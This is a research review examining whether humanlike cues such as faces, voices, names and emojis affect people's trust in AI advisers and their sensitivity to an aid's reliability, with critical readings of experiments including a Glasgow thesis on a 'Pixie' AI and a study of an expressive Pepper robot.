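Some of the cues were weak. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, Holbrook and colleagues' humanoid scored 2.6 and their text machine 2.3. Cohn and colleagues' synthetic voice raised humanlikeness by less than one point on a 25-point scale. Weak cues and failed manipulations are a good explanation for experiments in which nothing changed, such as the reactor experiment. They don't explain why people would rate an aid more highly and still not follow it. Tsuchiya and Baba's cues also made the advisers seem more human, but there was no detectable change in reliance.

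Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants and answer accordingly. Yee and colleagues worried that this could explain much of the small effect of faces. Participants can easily oblige on a questionnaire, because giving a friendly face a high mark has no consequences for them. When money is at stake, they have a reason to be less generous. In one investment game that Carter and colleagues describe, people preferred partners with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. The participants whom Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested with humanlike chatbots behaved similarly.

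Pak and colleagues rejected the possibility that their results came from participants trying to please the experimenter. They argued that each participant saw only one version of the app, so any pressure to please should have been the same in both groups. This isn't convincing, because participants who see the smiling doctor in one version can guess what the experimenter hopes for without seeing the gears in the other. Pak and colleagues also pointed out that stated trust differed between the two versions, but ratings are the measure people can most easily adjust to please someone.

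Humanlike cues might also make an aid more likable but reduce its authority as a machine. Scott-Sharoni proposes one version of this idea, that people's respect for automation leads them to expect more of a humanlike AI than of either a robotic one or a human, so it disappoints them. A simpler version is that people think machines are better at some tasks and humans at others. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which people followed an AI more than a human when counting, and a human more than an AI when interpreting images. If people judge aids this way, a face should reduce an aid's influence on factual questions and increase it on personal ones. Tsuchiya and Baba's results fit this prediction slightly, since switching rose by seven points on the dating task and did not rise on the income task, but the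 difference is well within chance. Scott-Sharoni's results on moral questions count against it, because a humanlike agent should have had the advantage on those questions.

Another, more mundane explanation is that a small change in trust rarely changes a decision. Pak and colleagues found that people agreed with the app 80% of the time when they trusted it at least as much as their own answer, and 34% of the time when they trusted it less. (They gave both ratings after choosing, so the choice may have influenced the ratings.) If people weigh the two against each other, a photograph that adds half a point of trust will matter only on questions where the two are nearly equal. Consistent with this, Holbrook and colleagues found that people who stood by their answer when the robot disagreed had started out about 67% confident, while those who gave in had started at 50%. If this explanation is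 right, humanlike cues will have small effects on behaviour in general and larger ones when users are unsure. It does not require people's ratings to be insincere, and it fits the evidence at least as well as the other explanations.

The effect may shrink further over time. Carter and colleagues describe a study in which novices trusted robots with humanlike head movements more than robots without them, until they understood what the robots could do. Most of these experiments lasted less than about an hour. People who use an assistant for months may come to ignore its face entirely, or they may grow attached to it, which a short experiment would miss.

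### What one level of reliability leaves open

Agreeing more with Pak and colleagues' app was sensible because it was more accurate than its users, but agreeing more with Holbrook and colleagues' robots was harmful because they were less accurate. Neither experiment shows what people would have done with a better or worse version of the same aid. Comparing the two doesn't help much, because they also differed in the task, the cues and whether people found out the right answers.

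Even a finding of no effect is ambiguous. If a humanlike cue can lower trust in a reliable aid and raise it in an unreliable one, as the unique-agent hypothesis suggests, the two effects will cancel out at some intermediate level of reliability. An experimenter who tested only an aid at that level would miss both. Experimenters often use an aid that is right about 70% of the time because it is neither very poor nor perfect, and this could well be close to the point where the effects cancel. To check, they need a design like Kulms and Kopp's, which crosses humanlike cues with different levels of reliability.

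## Whether people still tell good aids from poor ones when the aid seems human

Humanlike cues do limited harm if they only add a little trust to every aid, but they are more worrying if they make people treat good and bad aids alike, because users' experience of an aid's mistakes would then protect them less. Only a crossed design, which tests more and less humanlike aids at each level of reliability, can show whether this happens, and most of the available studies of this kind are small.

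In *More human-likeness, more trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) had people play a web-based puzzle game with an adviser that was a computer, a virtual character or a human. The advice was either good or of mixed quality. People said they trusted the more humanlike advisers more, but whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was. This suggests that people who trust an adviser more because it seems human still notice how good its advice is.

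Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024), in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, describe the same experiment differently. They report that behavioural trust was also higher with the virtual and human advisers than with the computer, although the quality of the advice mattered more. Kulms and Kopp's own summary is probably more reliable, but in both accounts people made more use of the better adviser, whatever it looked like.

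An online target-detection game tested calibration more directly. Before each of five rounds, players chose how many images to hand over to an automated system, and they classified the rest themselves. The experimenters knew which number would give the best performance. Each player's system had either high or low reliability and communicated in either a machinelike or a humanlike style. Players handed over too many images to the low-reliability system and too few to the high-reliability one.

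We would expect both errors if people start from a moderate level of trust and adjust it too little. Holland and colleagues' participants may also have adjusted too little, since their dependence on the aid changed much less than its reliability did. The style of communication affected how human and how trustworthy the system seemed, but apparently not how many images people gave it. If people respond weakly to reliability even when an aid is plainly a machine, a humanlike cue can do less to weaken that response.

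### Pixie and the plain AI

The most direct evidence that a humanlike cue makes people less sensitive to an aid's reliability comes from *Human or Machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow (Bailey, 2025). Bailey asked 44 people, mostly students, to locate 30 Google Earth screenshots. They had 90 seconds to name the continent, country and city, and they had two teammates, an AI and what they believed was another person. Bailey had prepared both teammates' answers in advance and usually made them disagree, so participants had to choose between them. The supposed human was right 30% of the time, while the AI was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% for the rest.

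The AI also came in two styles. The plain version was technical and only stated its answer. The humanlike version, called Pixie, expressed enthusiasm about joining the team and wrote in a warm style much like the human teammate's. Participants rated Pixie as more humanlike. After each location, they marked which teammate had influenced them on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), and rated both teammates' performance and their own confidence. They then saw the correct answer. Each of the four conditions had 11 people.

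| | Plain AI, 90% right | Plain AI, 60% right | Gap | Pixie, 90% right | Pixie, 60% right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the AI | 76.8 | 61.5 | 15.3 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 3.6 |
| Rating of the AI's performance | 87.2 | 75.0 | 12.2 | 79.0 | 76.9 | 2.1 |
| Confidence in own answer | 79.6 | 65.3 | 14.3 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 1.0 |
| Participants' correct answers | 73% | 46% | 27 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

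Reliability affected Pixie's influence much less than the plain AI's, and this interaction was statistically significant (p = .042). The interaction for correct answers was also significant (p = .025). Performance and confidence showed the same pattern, but their interactions were not significant (p = .099 and p = .071). These two results don't independently confirm the first two, because all four come from the same 44 people.

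Bailey concludes that people trusted the humanlike AI, Pixie, more than the plain AI when reliability was low. But the unreliable Pixie had only about four points more influence than the unreliable plain AI, which could easily be chance (p = .73). Reliability made less difference to Pixie's influence mostly because the reliable Pixie had eight points less influence than the reliable plain AI, though that difference wasn't significant either (p = .23). So the humanlike manner may have made people trust a good aid less, rather than trust a poor one more.

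Answers to a question about trust at the end of the experiment suggested the opposite. Participants trusted the two reliable versions equally, but trusted the unreliable Pixie a full point more than the unreliable plain AI (p = .065). They also rated the unreliable Pixie as significantly more intelligent than the unreliable plain AI. It is therefore unclear which of the opposing results is real, if either is.

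### When a smaller gap is not a mistake

The table doesn't establish that Pixie's users were badly calibrated. The human teammate was right only 30% of the time, so the AI was the better guide even when it was right 60% of the time. Someone who couldn't judge the pictures should have followed the AI every time in all four conditions. They would have got 90% right with the good AI and 60% with the poor one, while showing no sensitivity to reliability.

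Real participants did worse than this with every version. When the plain AI was unreliable, people relied less on it and more on a teammate who was wrong even more often, and they got 46% of locations right, compared with 54% with the unreliable Pixie. Their scepticism of the plain AI reduced the number of correct answers they gave, though a designer who saw only the influence ratings might think it was appropriate.

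Pixie's extra influence is too small to explain its users' higher score, though. Suppose participants always accept one teammate's answer, follow the AI a share s of the time, and cannot tell which answers are right. With the 60% AI, their accuracy is

0.6s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.3s

To raise their accuracy from 46% to 54% just by following the AI more often, people would have to follow it about 80% of the time instead of 53%. The influence ratings differed by less than four points. If those ratings roughly reflect how often people followed the AI, that difference would explain only about one percentage point of accuracy. So either the eight-point advantage is largely due to chance, or Pixie's users were better at choosing which of its answers to accept.

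Participants may well have been better at choosing because Pixie gave them more information. Bailey based the written answers of Pixie and the human teammate on how players of a geography game reason from clues such as architecture, languages and road signs. Participants could compare those clues with the picture, whereas the plain AI just stated a location and gave them nothing to check. If being able to check the clues is what helped, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of explanations than about the effect of seeming human.

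Pixie also wrote like the human teammate, and it is harder to remember which of two advisers was right last time when they write alike. This alone could make people less sensitive to Pixie's reliability, even if they felt no warmth towards it. Both explanations are guesses, but a further condition in which the AI gave the same reasons in dry, impersonal prose would have tested them.

### Errors in the thesis

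Some of the thesis's claims contradict its own numbers. One sentence gives the AI's two reliability levels as 60% and 30%, but the rest of the chapter gives them as 90% and 60%. The higher pair fits the participants' scores better, since people with the more reliable AI got about 71% of locations right.

The table that compares accuracy between pairs of conditions has a more serious problem. Its labels imply that people did three points better with the unreliable Pixie than with the reliable one, but the text gives 54% for the unreliable Pixie and 69% for the reliable one. Swapping the labels for the unreliable Pixie and the reliable plain AI makes every comparison fit the text. With the labels swapped, the difference between the unreliable Pixie (54%) and the unreliable plain AI (46%) is not significant (p = .109).

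Participants rated the performance of Pixie, the humanlike AI, about eight points lower than the plain AI's when both were reliable, and two points higher when both were unreliable. Bailey also describes these ratings incorrectly in two places, claiming in the results that participants saw Pixie as the better performer, and in the discussion that they saw it as the worse performer, especially when it was unreliable.

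None of these errors affects the interaction in the influence ratings, where the averages and the statistical model agree. The small sample is a bigger concern. Pixie narrowed the gap by an estimated 11.7 points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 23), and with so few people, any estimate below about 11 points would have been nonsignificant. If the true effect were five points, any significant estimate of it would have been at least twice too large. Bailey also tested nine different outcomes, and none of the three significant interactions would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

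### The same task with emojis

In a second experiment, Bailey gave the same kind of location task to 43 people online and excluded three for failing attention checks. Again, the AI was right either 90% or 60% of the time and the human teammate 30%, and participants learned the correct answer after each location. Each person saw ten answers from the AI with face emojis, ten with other emojis such as flags and weather symbols, and ten with no emojis.

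Neither emojis nor, surprisingly, reliability made a significant difference to the AI's influence or to how much people said they trusted it after each location. Across all six combinations of reliability and emoji type, average trust was between 63 and 66 points and average influence was between 64 and 67. People still got more locations right with the more reliable AI, as they would if they followed both versions equally often.

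This looks like severe insensitivity to reliability, and it resembles the small gap for Pixie. However, ChatGPT wrote all the AI's answers, including those without emojis, after Bailey told it to imitate a human playing a geography game. The study had no plain AI for comparison, so the insensitivity could be due to the humanlike writing, the online setting or participants paying little attention to the rating scales. The emojis were a weak test because they made the AI more likeable but not more humanlike.

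In a longer questionnaire at the end of each block, reliability did affect trust, but according to Bailey's discussion, people found the less reliable AI more familiar and trustworthy. Bailey suggests that they may have been used to AI that performed poorly, because the media were reporting widely on ChatGPT's limitations at the time.

The thesis also reports that emojis improved ratings of the AI's performance, but this result is doubtful because the reported differences between emoji conditions match the averages listed for the human teammate, not the AI. One set of labels is probably wrong.

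### Polite and rude automation

An aid can behave like a considerate person without having a name or a face. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, considered the manners of "largely unpersonified" machines in critical jobs. In an experiment, users diagnosed aircraft engine faults with an automated adviser that varied in etiquette and reliability. Bad etiquette, such as repeated interruptions, sometimes made people less efficient at diagnosing faults with the reliable adviser. People also worked more efficiently with the unreliable adviser when its etiquette was good.

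Good manners could make up for an aid's poor reliability without hiding it, because politeness might help equally at both levels of reliability and leave users just as sensitive to the difference. Efficiency is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because an adviser that interrupts less gives its user more time to think, which could improve diagnosis without changing trust.

*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) tested automation that was right 60% or 80% of the time, again with no humanlike appearance. Bad etiquette could make people rely on the automation more. This improved performance with the most capable version, which was 80% reliable and did more of the decision-making, but also increased workload and lowered people's self-confidence. Perhaps people gave in to the rude system because it was pushy, which helped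 when the system was good.

The automation's manners affected how well people worked with it in these experiments, but the direction of the effect varied. The experiments give little reason to think that politeness consistently makes it harder to tell good automation from bad. They also provide little evidence about voices or names, since a machine can be polite without anyone seeing it as human.

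### A human voice with false clues

Westby and colleagues tested how people respond to a human voice when its advice is extremely good or extremely bad. They put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four, who met by video call and spent up to 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An audio-only agent called the Puzzle Master gave each team six clues at fixed times. The clues were either true or false. For example, when a curse depended on how far apart the gems were, some teams heard a clue about the distance between them and others heard a false clue about their size. The voice was either a recording of an actor or a synthetic voice that listeners in a pretest had recognised as nonhuman.

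Afterwards, people trusted the agent far more when its clues were true. On a questionnaire with a range of 24 points, true clues raised trust by 15.6 points when the voice was synthetic and by 12.4 points when it was human. The human voice narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, or about a fifth, but this was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the human voice could have done anything from narrowing the gap by almost 60% to widening it by about 15%. Westby and colleagues conclude that people trusted the unhelpful agent no differently whether its voice was human or robotic, but with only five teams in each condition, the study could have missed a substantial difference.

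The teams' progress gives no sign that the human voice misled them. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had reached 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than teams with false ones, and the type of voice made no significant difference. By the end, the advantage of true clues was no longer significant, partly because several teams with false clues realised the agent was unhelpful and then made quick progress. Unlike a lone chatbot user, team members could compare notes with each other and test a clue against the puzzle.

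More surprisingly, when the clues were false, people rated the agent with the human voice as more humanlike than the one with the synthetic voice. When the clues were true, they rated it as less humanlike. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected a human-sounding agent to struggle with a hard puzzle as they did, and a robotic one to know the answers. Results differed across the three earlier robot experiments that Westby and colleagues cite, in which a robot's mistakes or odd behaviour made it seem more human, less human, or neither.

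The quality of an aid's advice may change how human it seems, which makes a crossed design harder to interpret. In the puzzle experiment, the agent seemed more humanlike with a human voice than with a synthetic one only when its clues were false. If the human voice had significantly changed trust at only one level of helpfulness, it would have been hard to tell whether people were judging reliability differently or the voice had failed to make the helpful agent seem more human.

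In Bailey's results, how human the aid seemed may also have depended on its reliability. Pixie seemed more human than the plain AI by about 1.5 points when unreliable and 0.8 when reliable, although chance could explain the difference between those figures. In the emoji experiment, participants rated the less reliable AI as significantly more humanlike. Researchers testing whether seeming human makes people less sensitive to an aid's reliability therefore need to check how human the aid seems at each level of reliability, not just on average.

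### How strong the case for blunting is

Bailey's 2×2 experiment and the puzzle experiment disagree less than their p-values suggest. Pixie narrowed the gap in influence between good and poor aids by about three quarters, and the human voice narrowed the gap in trust by about a fifth. The outcomes aren't strictly comparable, but both estimates are so imprecise that they are consistent with a true reduction of about a quarter. The puzzle experiment is also consistent with no reduction, as is Kulms and Kopp's finding that only the quality of advice affected whether people took it.

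Studies have therefore not established that people are worse at telling good aids from poor ones when the aid seems human. The hypothesis is reasonable, and one significant result for influence supports it, but that result came from a small experiment in which the humanlike aid also gave better explanations. A large effect from any humanlike cue seems unlikely, because people did not take mixed advice too readily from Kulms and Kopp's more humanlike advisers. Studies could easily have missed a modest effect. If a cue narrowed the gap in influence between good and poor aids by a quarter, an experiment like Bailey's would need more than 700 participants, instead of 44, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

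The evidence is better that people respond to reliability, though not always enough. Westby and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which a robot's performance mattered much more for trust than attributes such as its personality or humanlikeness. In the image-sorting game, communication style apparently didn't affect how badly players divided the work. Designers would probably improve calibration more by making a system's reliability easier to see than by making it sound less human.

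These experiments also gave each participant an aid whose reliability stayed roughly constant, so a poor aid had no earlier good performance to make people loyal to it. The usual argument that humanlikeness makes people forgiving concerns a different case, an aid that earns their trust and then begins to fail.

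## What happens to trust when a humanlike aid starts making errors

Suppose Emma, the chatbot with a name and a friendly voice, and the plain text box both give good advice for a month, then start getting half their answers wrong. One prediction is that Emma's users will lose trust more slowly, because they treat its mistakes as they would a colleague's. The opposite prediction is that they will lose more trust, because a failure by something that seems like a person feels like a betrayal rather than a malfunction. The psychologists Ewart de Visser and Frank Krueger helped run the main experiment supporting each prediction, ten years apart.

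### Slower loss of trust

In the three experiments in *Almost Human*, de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. People lost trust more slowly in the more humanlike advisers, an effect the researchers called trust resilience. The differences between advisers were larger when people faced more uncertainty, and largely disappeared when the researchers added humanlike trust repair, such as an apology after a mistake.

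The role of uncertainty makes sense, because someone who can check every answer has little reason to rely on an impression of the adviser's character. It is also worrying, because misplaced patience with an aid's errors would most hurt users who can't check its answers.

For designers, the difference in trust between the avatar and the computer matters more than the difference between the human and the computer. People who think a human is advising them have some reason to be patient, since a human may notice a mistake and try harder. Designers can give Emma a face but not that ability, so patience with a human adviser is weak evidence about patience with Emma.

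A slower loss of trust can also mean two different things. If trust in a computer falls from 90 points to 40 while trust in an avatar falls from 75 to 40, the avatar has lost less trust, but people never trust it more than the computer. We would expect a pattern like this if people expect machines to be nearly perfect, as the unique-agent hypothesis holds. If both start at 90 and the computer falls to 40 but the avatar only to 60, people are more willing to depend on the failing avatar and may accept more of its wrong answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report how much people trust each adviser at the end as well as how far trust has dropped. They also have to measure what people do with the advice, since trust ratings and behaviour often differ.

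### An attempt to replicate the result

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tested the same idea with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final decision. Everyone worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally 0%. Some participants first watched a video introducing the agents.

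Hapsari and colleagues found that trust declined differently for different agents, but they found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. They published the study as an abstract that doesn't give the size of the differences, so it is hard to say whether they ruled out an effect as large as the original one.

Some features of the design may have hidden a real effect. If Hapsari and colleagues divided the words evenly, each participant saw only 24 recommendations from each agent, with six at each level of reliability. That would have left little time for trust to fall gradually as the agent went from perfect to useless. If participants met the agents one after another, those who had seen the first become unreliable may have expected the same of the next, regardless of its appearance.

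The replication's task should also have made resilience more likely to appear, because people guessing at foreign words are presumably very uncertain, and de Visser and colleagues found the largest differences under uncertainty. On balance, the replication suggests that resilience is either smaller than the original experiments implied or dependent on details of the task or the agents that nobody has identified.

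Customer-service chatbots provide a little more evidence. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) concluded that its results challenged the effect of humanlikeness on trust. It did report trust resilience, but used the term to mean that a breakdown in one task damaged trust and the damage did not carry over to the next task. This result doesn't support the idea that a humanlike manner reduces the loss of trust after an error, because people can recover trust quickly even if they also lost it quickly.

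### Why resilience is not calibration

Resilient trust probably benefits the company that sells the aid, but whether it benefits the user depends on what has gone wrong with the aid.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben both expect an aid to be right 90% of the time. Ana's expectation has the weight of 10 past answers, nine of them right. Ben's has the weight of 40 past answers, 36 of them right. The aid then gets only five of its next ten answers right. If Ana and Ben both pool the old answers with the new ones, they now expect the following accuracy:

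Ana: (9 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 70%

Ben: (36 + 5) / (40 + 10) = 82%

Ben's trust is more resilient. The table shows how far off each of them is if the aid stays at 50% and if it goes back to 90%.

| | Ana expects 70% | Ben expects 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting decline (aid is now 50% reliable) | 20 points too high | 32 points too high |
| Passing lapse (aid is 90% reliable again) | 20 points too low | 8 points too low |

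Suppose Ana and Ben would each get 75% of questions right alone, and follow the aid only while they expect it to do better than that. If the aid's accuracy has permanently dropped to 50%, Ana stops following it after about six answers and Ben after about 24. Over the 18 questions in between, Ben gets four or five more wrong than Ana does.

If the aid recovers after ten answers, Ben keeps following it and benefits. Ana's expectation climbs back to 75% after about seven more answers, provided she keeps comparing the aid's answers with the correct ones. She gets about one fewer answer right while she waits, which roughly cancels what she gained by working alone during the last part of the lapse, so her quick loss of trust does her almost no harm. But if she stops looking at the aid altogether, she never finds out that it has recovered, and from then on she gets about 15 fewer right answers per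 100 questions than she could have.

Slow updating is therefore most useful when lapses tend to pass and people who give up on an aid rarely come back to it. When the decline lasts, slow updating leads users to accept more wrong answers. Users often can't tell whether a decline will last, but the number of recent errors gives them a clue. An aid that is still 90% reliable will get two or more answers wrong out of ten about a quarter of the time, so two mistakes are no reason to abandon it. It will get five or more wrong only about once in 600 runs of ten, so after a run that bad, either the aid has changed or it was never as good as it seemed. If it has changed, even Ana trusts it too much, because she still counts old answers that are no longer evidence of how reliable it is.

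How quickly Ben should change his mind about the aid depends on how many of its answers he has seen, not on what it looks like. If he has seen 40, he is right to change his mind slowly. But if he has seen only ten, and the aid's friendly manner makes him behave as if he had seen 40, he will change his mind too slowly.

A humanlike cue might also change how people explain an error. Kormylo (2023), in *A Jagged Little Pill*, cites a suggestion from earlier research that people see a human's mistake as random but an algorithm's mistake as a sign that the whole system is flawed. If a face makes people judge a program as they would a human, they may mistake a lasting fault for a random error. Programs do have temporary faults, such as a lost connection to a database, but they don't get tired or distracted, and a program that lacks some piece of knowledge will usually still lack it the next day.

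In the experiments by de Visser and colleagues and by Hapsari and colleagues, the advice got steadily worse. Once an adviser was doing worse than participants could do alone, it was a mistake for them to keep trusting and following it. These experiments can show whether a humanlike adviser keeps people's trust for longer, but they are not a fair test of whether this lasting trust is ever useful, because such a test would need an adviser whose advice improves again.

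Trust repair raises the same problem. An apology should restore a user's trust only if it is evidence about the next answer, for example if it reports that someone has found and fixed the fault. An apology alone doesn't make the aid more reliable. De Visser and colleagues found that repair largely removed the differences between their advisers. If it did so by raising trust in the computer, then a text box that apologises well could keep users' trust as long as Emma does, and a designer who removed Emma's face to prevent overtrust would also have to consider the aid's apologies.

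### A charming robot that misbehaves

The best recent evidence for the opposite prediction comes from Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. They tested 50 healthy adult men with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, in laboratory sessions of about two and a half hours each. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met one that followed the same script but stayed motionless. A hidden human operator controlled both. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure more fully.

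Each man had three sessions with his robot. A session began with four minutes of small talk about things like travel, food or superpowers. The man then imagined being stranded on an island and picked the most useful of three items, and the robot argued for one he hadn't picked. Finally he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could change his ranking. The robot spoke sensibly in the first two sessions. In the third it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself. The researchers surveyed the men's trust after each session and counted from video how often they changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

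In the faulty session, the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half, and stated trust dropped sharply for both versions. Expressiveness didn't protect the robot from this loss of trust, which counts against the idea that trust in humanlike aids is more resilient to errors.

It is much less clear whether expressiveness made the damage worse, and the researchers and their universities describe this result differently. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* goes further and states that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and more dramatically. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, write that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot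 was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded. Despite its headline, this account by four of the researchers is the most cautious of the three. It also fits Drexel University's report that the case for an extra penalty relies on exploratory analyses of brain activity and hormones. The evidence that errors reduced trust and influence is solid, but the additional harm from expressiveness is still a hypothesis.

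The behavioural result is also hard to apply to reliance on good or bad advice, because the painting and island tasks were both matters of opinion. In the third session the robot's arguments were worse, so a man may have ignored them because they made no sense, even if he trusted the robot as much as before. The robot was both rude and illogical in that session, so we can't tell which had the larger effect.

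The faulty session also always came last, after each man had sat through two rounds of the robot disagreeing with him. Topoglu and colleagues ran validation analyses in which the order varied, and the results supported their overall pattern only weakly, though in the same direction. Order can matter with robots. *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026) describes a later study in which people worked with robots over four days. Those who began with a faulty robot reported greater rapport when they switched to one that worked properly.

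If the extra penalty is real, it may be good for users. Krueger calls it "fragility", which is how it would look to someone who wants people to keep using the robot. But someone deciding whether to take a faulty robot's advice benefits from losing trust quickly, and a cue that speeds up that loss makes trust more sensitive to reliability. Losing trust quickly would be a disadvantage if the robot was only rude and its advice was still sound. De Visser told George Mason University that trust in such robots should be calibrated, not just maximised.

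### What the brain and hormone measures can support

The researchers used functional near-infrared spectroscopy to record brain activity during a conversation. A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain. They focused on two regions. Ayaz and colleagues explain that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex monitors uncertainty and responds to broken expectations, while the medial prefrontal cortex helps people work out what others intend. The researchers also collected saliva three times to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding.

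When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in both regions and became more closely coordinated between them. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. This chain did not appear with the motionless robot. The researchers infer that people took the expressive robot's errors as a social offence and the motionless robot's as a technical glitch.

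That explanation is plausible, but brain activity alone can't confirm it, because the same regions respond to other things. In the next part of Topoglu's research, people worked with a robot on joint mental tasks, and it was the well-behaved robot that increased prefrontal activity. Harder physical tasks also increased it. More prefrontal activity may therefore mean that someone is offended, absorbed or working hard. It is also unclear whether a brain response to an error predicts what people do next. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes brain responses to errors by automated agents that were 60% or 90% reliable, but could not establish whether a stronger response led people to comply less with an agent later.

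The small groups also weaken the claim that the chain appeared only with the expressive robot. With 25 people in a group and one measurement from each, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the correlation were 0.4 in one group and zero in the other, the chain would seem to exist only for expressive robots, yet the two correlations would not differ significantly from each other. Repeated measurements from the same people would help somewhat, but finding a link in only one group would still be weak evidence that the link differs between the groups.

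The oxytocin results are even harder to interpret. According to Drexel University, oxytocin rose when either version of the robot made mistakes, so the rise isn't evidence that people took the expressive robot's errors personally. Oxytocin was linked to trust only with the expressive robot. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that the hormone made people more vigilant.

Earlier research mostly pointed the other way. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment by Baumgartner and colleagues in which people sent money to strangers who could keep it or share the proceeds. After learning that the strangers had kept the money about half the time, people given a placebo sent less, but people given oxytocin did not. Oxytocin thus seemed to protect trust after a betrayal, whereas in the Pepper experiment higher oxytocin went with lower trust. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since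 giving people a hormone is different from measuring how much they produce. But even the effect of a dose is in doubt, because *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce such effects.

The relationship between oxytocin and trust may not be simple. *U-Shaped Relation between Plasma Oxytocin Levels and Behavior in the Trust Game* reports that people with the highest and lowest blood oxytocin levels trusted others about 16% more than people in the middle did. The pattern was significant only in men, who were the only participants in the Pepper experiment. If the relationship is U-shaped, a rise in oxytocin could go with either more or less trust, depending on a person's starting level.

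These measures suggest why an expressive robot's errors might affect people differently, and a larger experiment could test the idea. They aren't evidence that people lost more trust in the expressive robot or took less of its advice.

### When an error feels like a betrayal

INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* gives a theoretical argument that humanlike machines lose more trust when they fail. An AI with a name, a gender and a voice seems more able to think and act for itself. The more it seems to do so, the more people hold it responsible for what happens, and the less they think about its designer. People also dislike having their trust violated, beyond whatever they lose as a result, which economists call betrayal aversion. If an AI that seems to act for itself can betray its users in a way that a tool can't, people will expect a failure to hurt more and will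 be more reluctant to depend on it.

The same argument allows that a humanlike AI may also seem more capable and better-intentioned, which would increase trust. Because the theory doesn't specify how large these opposing effects are, it is compatible with almost any result.

Kormylo tested betrayal aversion directly. In the main experiment, 275 people recruited online played 40 rounds of a trading game for real money. In each round they could decide for themselves how much to invest in a risky asset or use an expert's advice. Some had a human adviser, whom they met by video, and others had an algorithm, but the same algorithm produced the advice in both cases. Kormylo warned some participants of a slight chance that the adviser would make a self-interested decision at their expense, warned others of a slight chance of an accidental error, and gave a control group neither warning.

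The warning about self-interest reduced use of the human adviser by about 16% (p = .024) and did not significantly change use of the algorithm (p = .43). People who avoided the human adviser for this reason earned almost 20% less, though that estimate was less certain (p = .07). In a second experiment with students, use of the human adviser fell 12%, which was not quite significant (p = .09), and the effect was significantly weaker for the algorithm. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, the journal version, also concludes that people were averse to betrayal by a human adviser but not by an algorithm.

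People were wary of a human adviser who might cheat them, but a warning about accidental errors made no difference to how much they used one (p = .92). Kormylo's results therefore give no reason to think users would punish Emma's honest mistakes more harshly than a text box's, even if they came to see Emma as fully human. But making an algorithm more humanlike might bring back the fear of betrayal, and users might judge its mistakes more harshly if they looked self-serving, as when a shopping assistant keeps recommending its owner's products.

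Kormylo's participants reacted only to a warning, and people who have actually lost money through an adviser's mistake may be less forgiving. The experiments also compared a human with a plain algorithm and included no humanlike algorithm, so they can't show how much of the fear of betrayal a name and a voice would bring back. Those features may not even be necessary. Kormylo cites research by Koehler and Gershoff in which safety products such as airbags and vaccines made people feel betrayed. A plain text box that gives dangerous medical advice might do the same, because people counted on it to keep them safe.

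Some of these results could differ because the aids made different kinds of error. De Visser and colleagues' advisers gave increasingly bad advice, and people were more patient with the humanlike ones. Pepper's charm didn't help when it interrupted people and argued nonsense. Kormylo's participants minded the prospect of selfishness but not of accidents. Perhaps people are more patient with a humanlike aid when it makes honest mistakes, but not when its behaviour would be offensive in a person. This is only a guess, and the small maze experiment by Alarcon and colleagues, which included both incompetent and selfish partners, found no difference between humans and robots. If the guess is right, the bigger risk with a chatbot like Emma is that people will be too patient, because most of its errors will be polite, fluent answers that are wrong.

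## Humanlike cues that tell the user when the aid may be wrong

Emma's errors are hard to spot because they sound as polite and fluent as its correct answers. If Emma hesitated before answers that were likely to be wrong, users could accept the answers it gave without hesitation and check the rest.

People already signal to one another when they may be wrong. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists timing, intonation, loudness and voice quality as ways speakers show how certain they are. In writing, people can show this with hedges such as "maybe". Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, count such hedges among the cues that make a language model seem human, and point out that a model can produce them without the mental abilities they imply. A hesitant manner is therefore as easy to fake as a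 smiling photograph, but it can change from one answer to the next, which a photograph usually doesn't.

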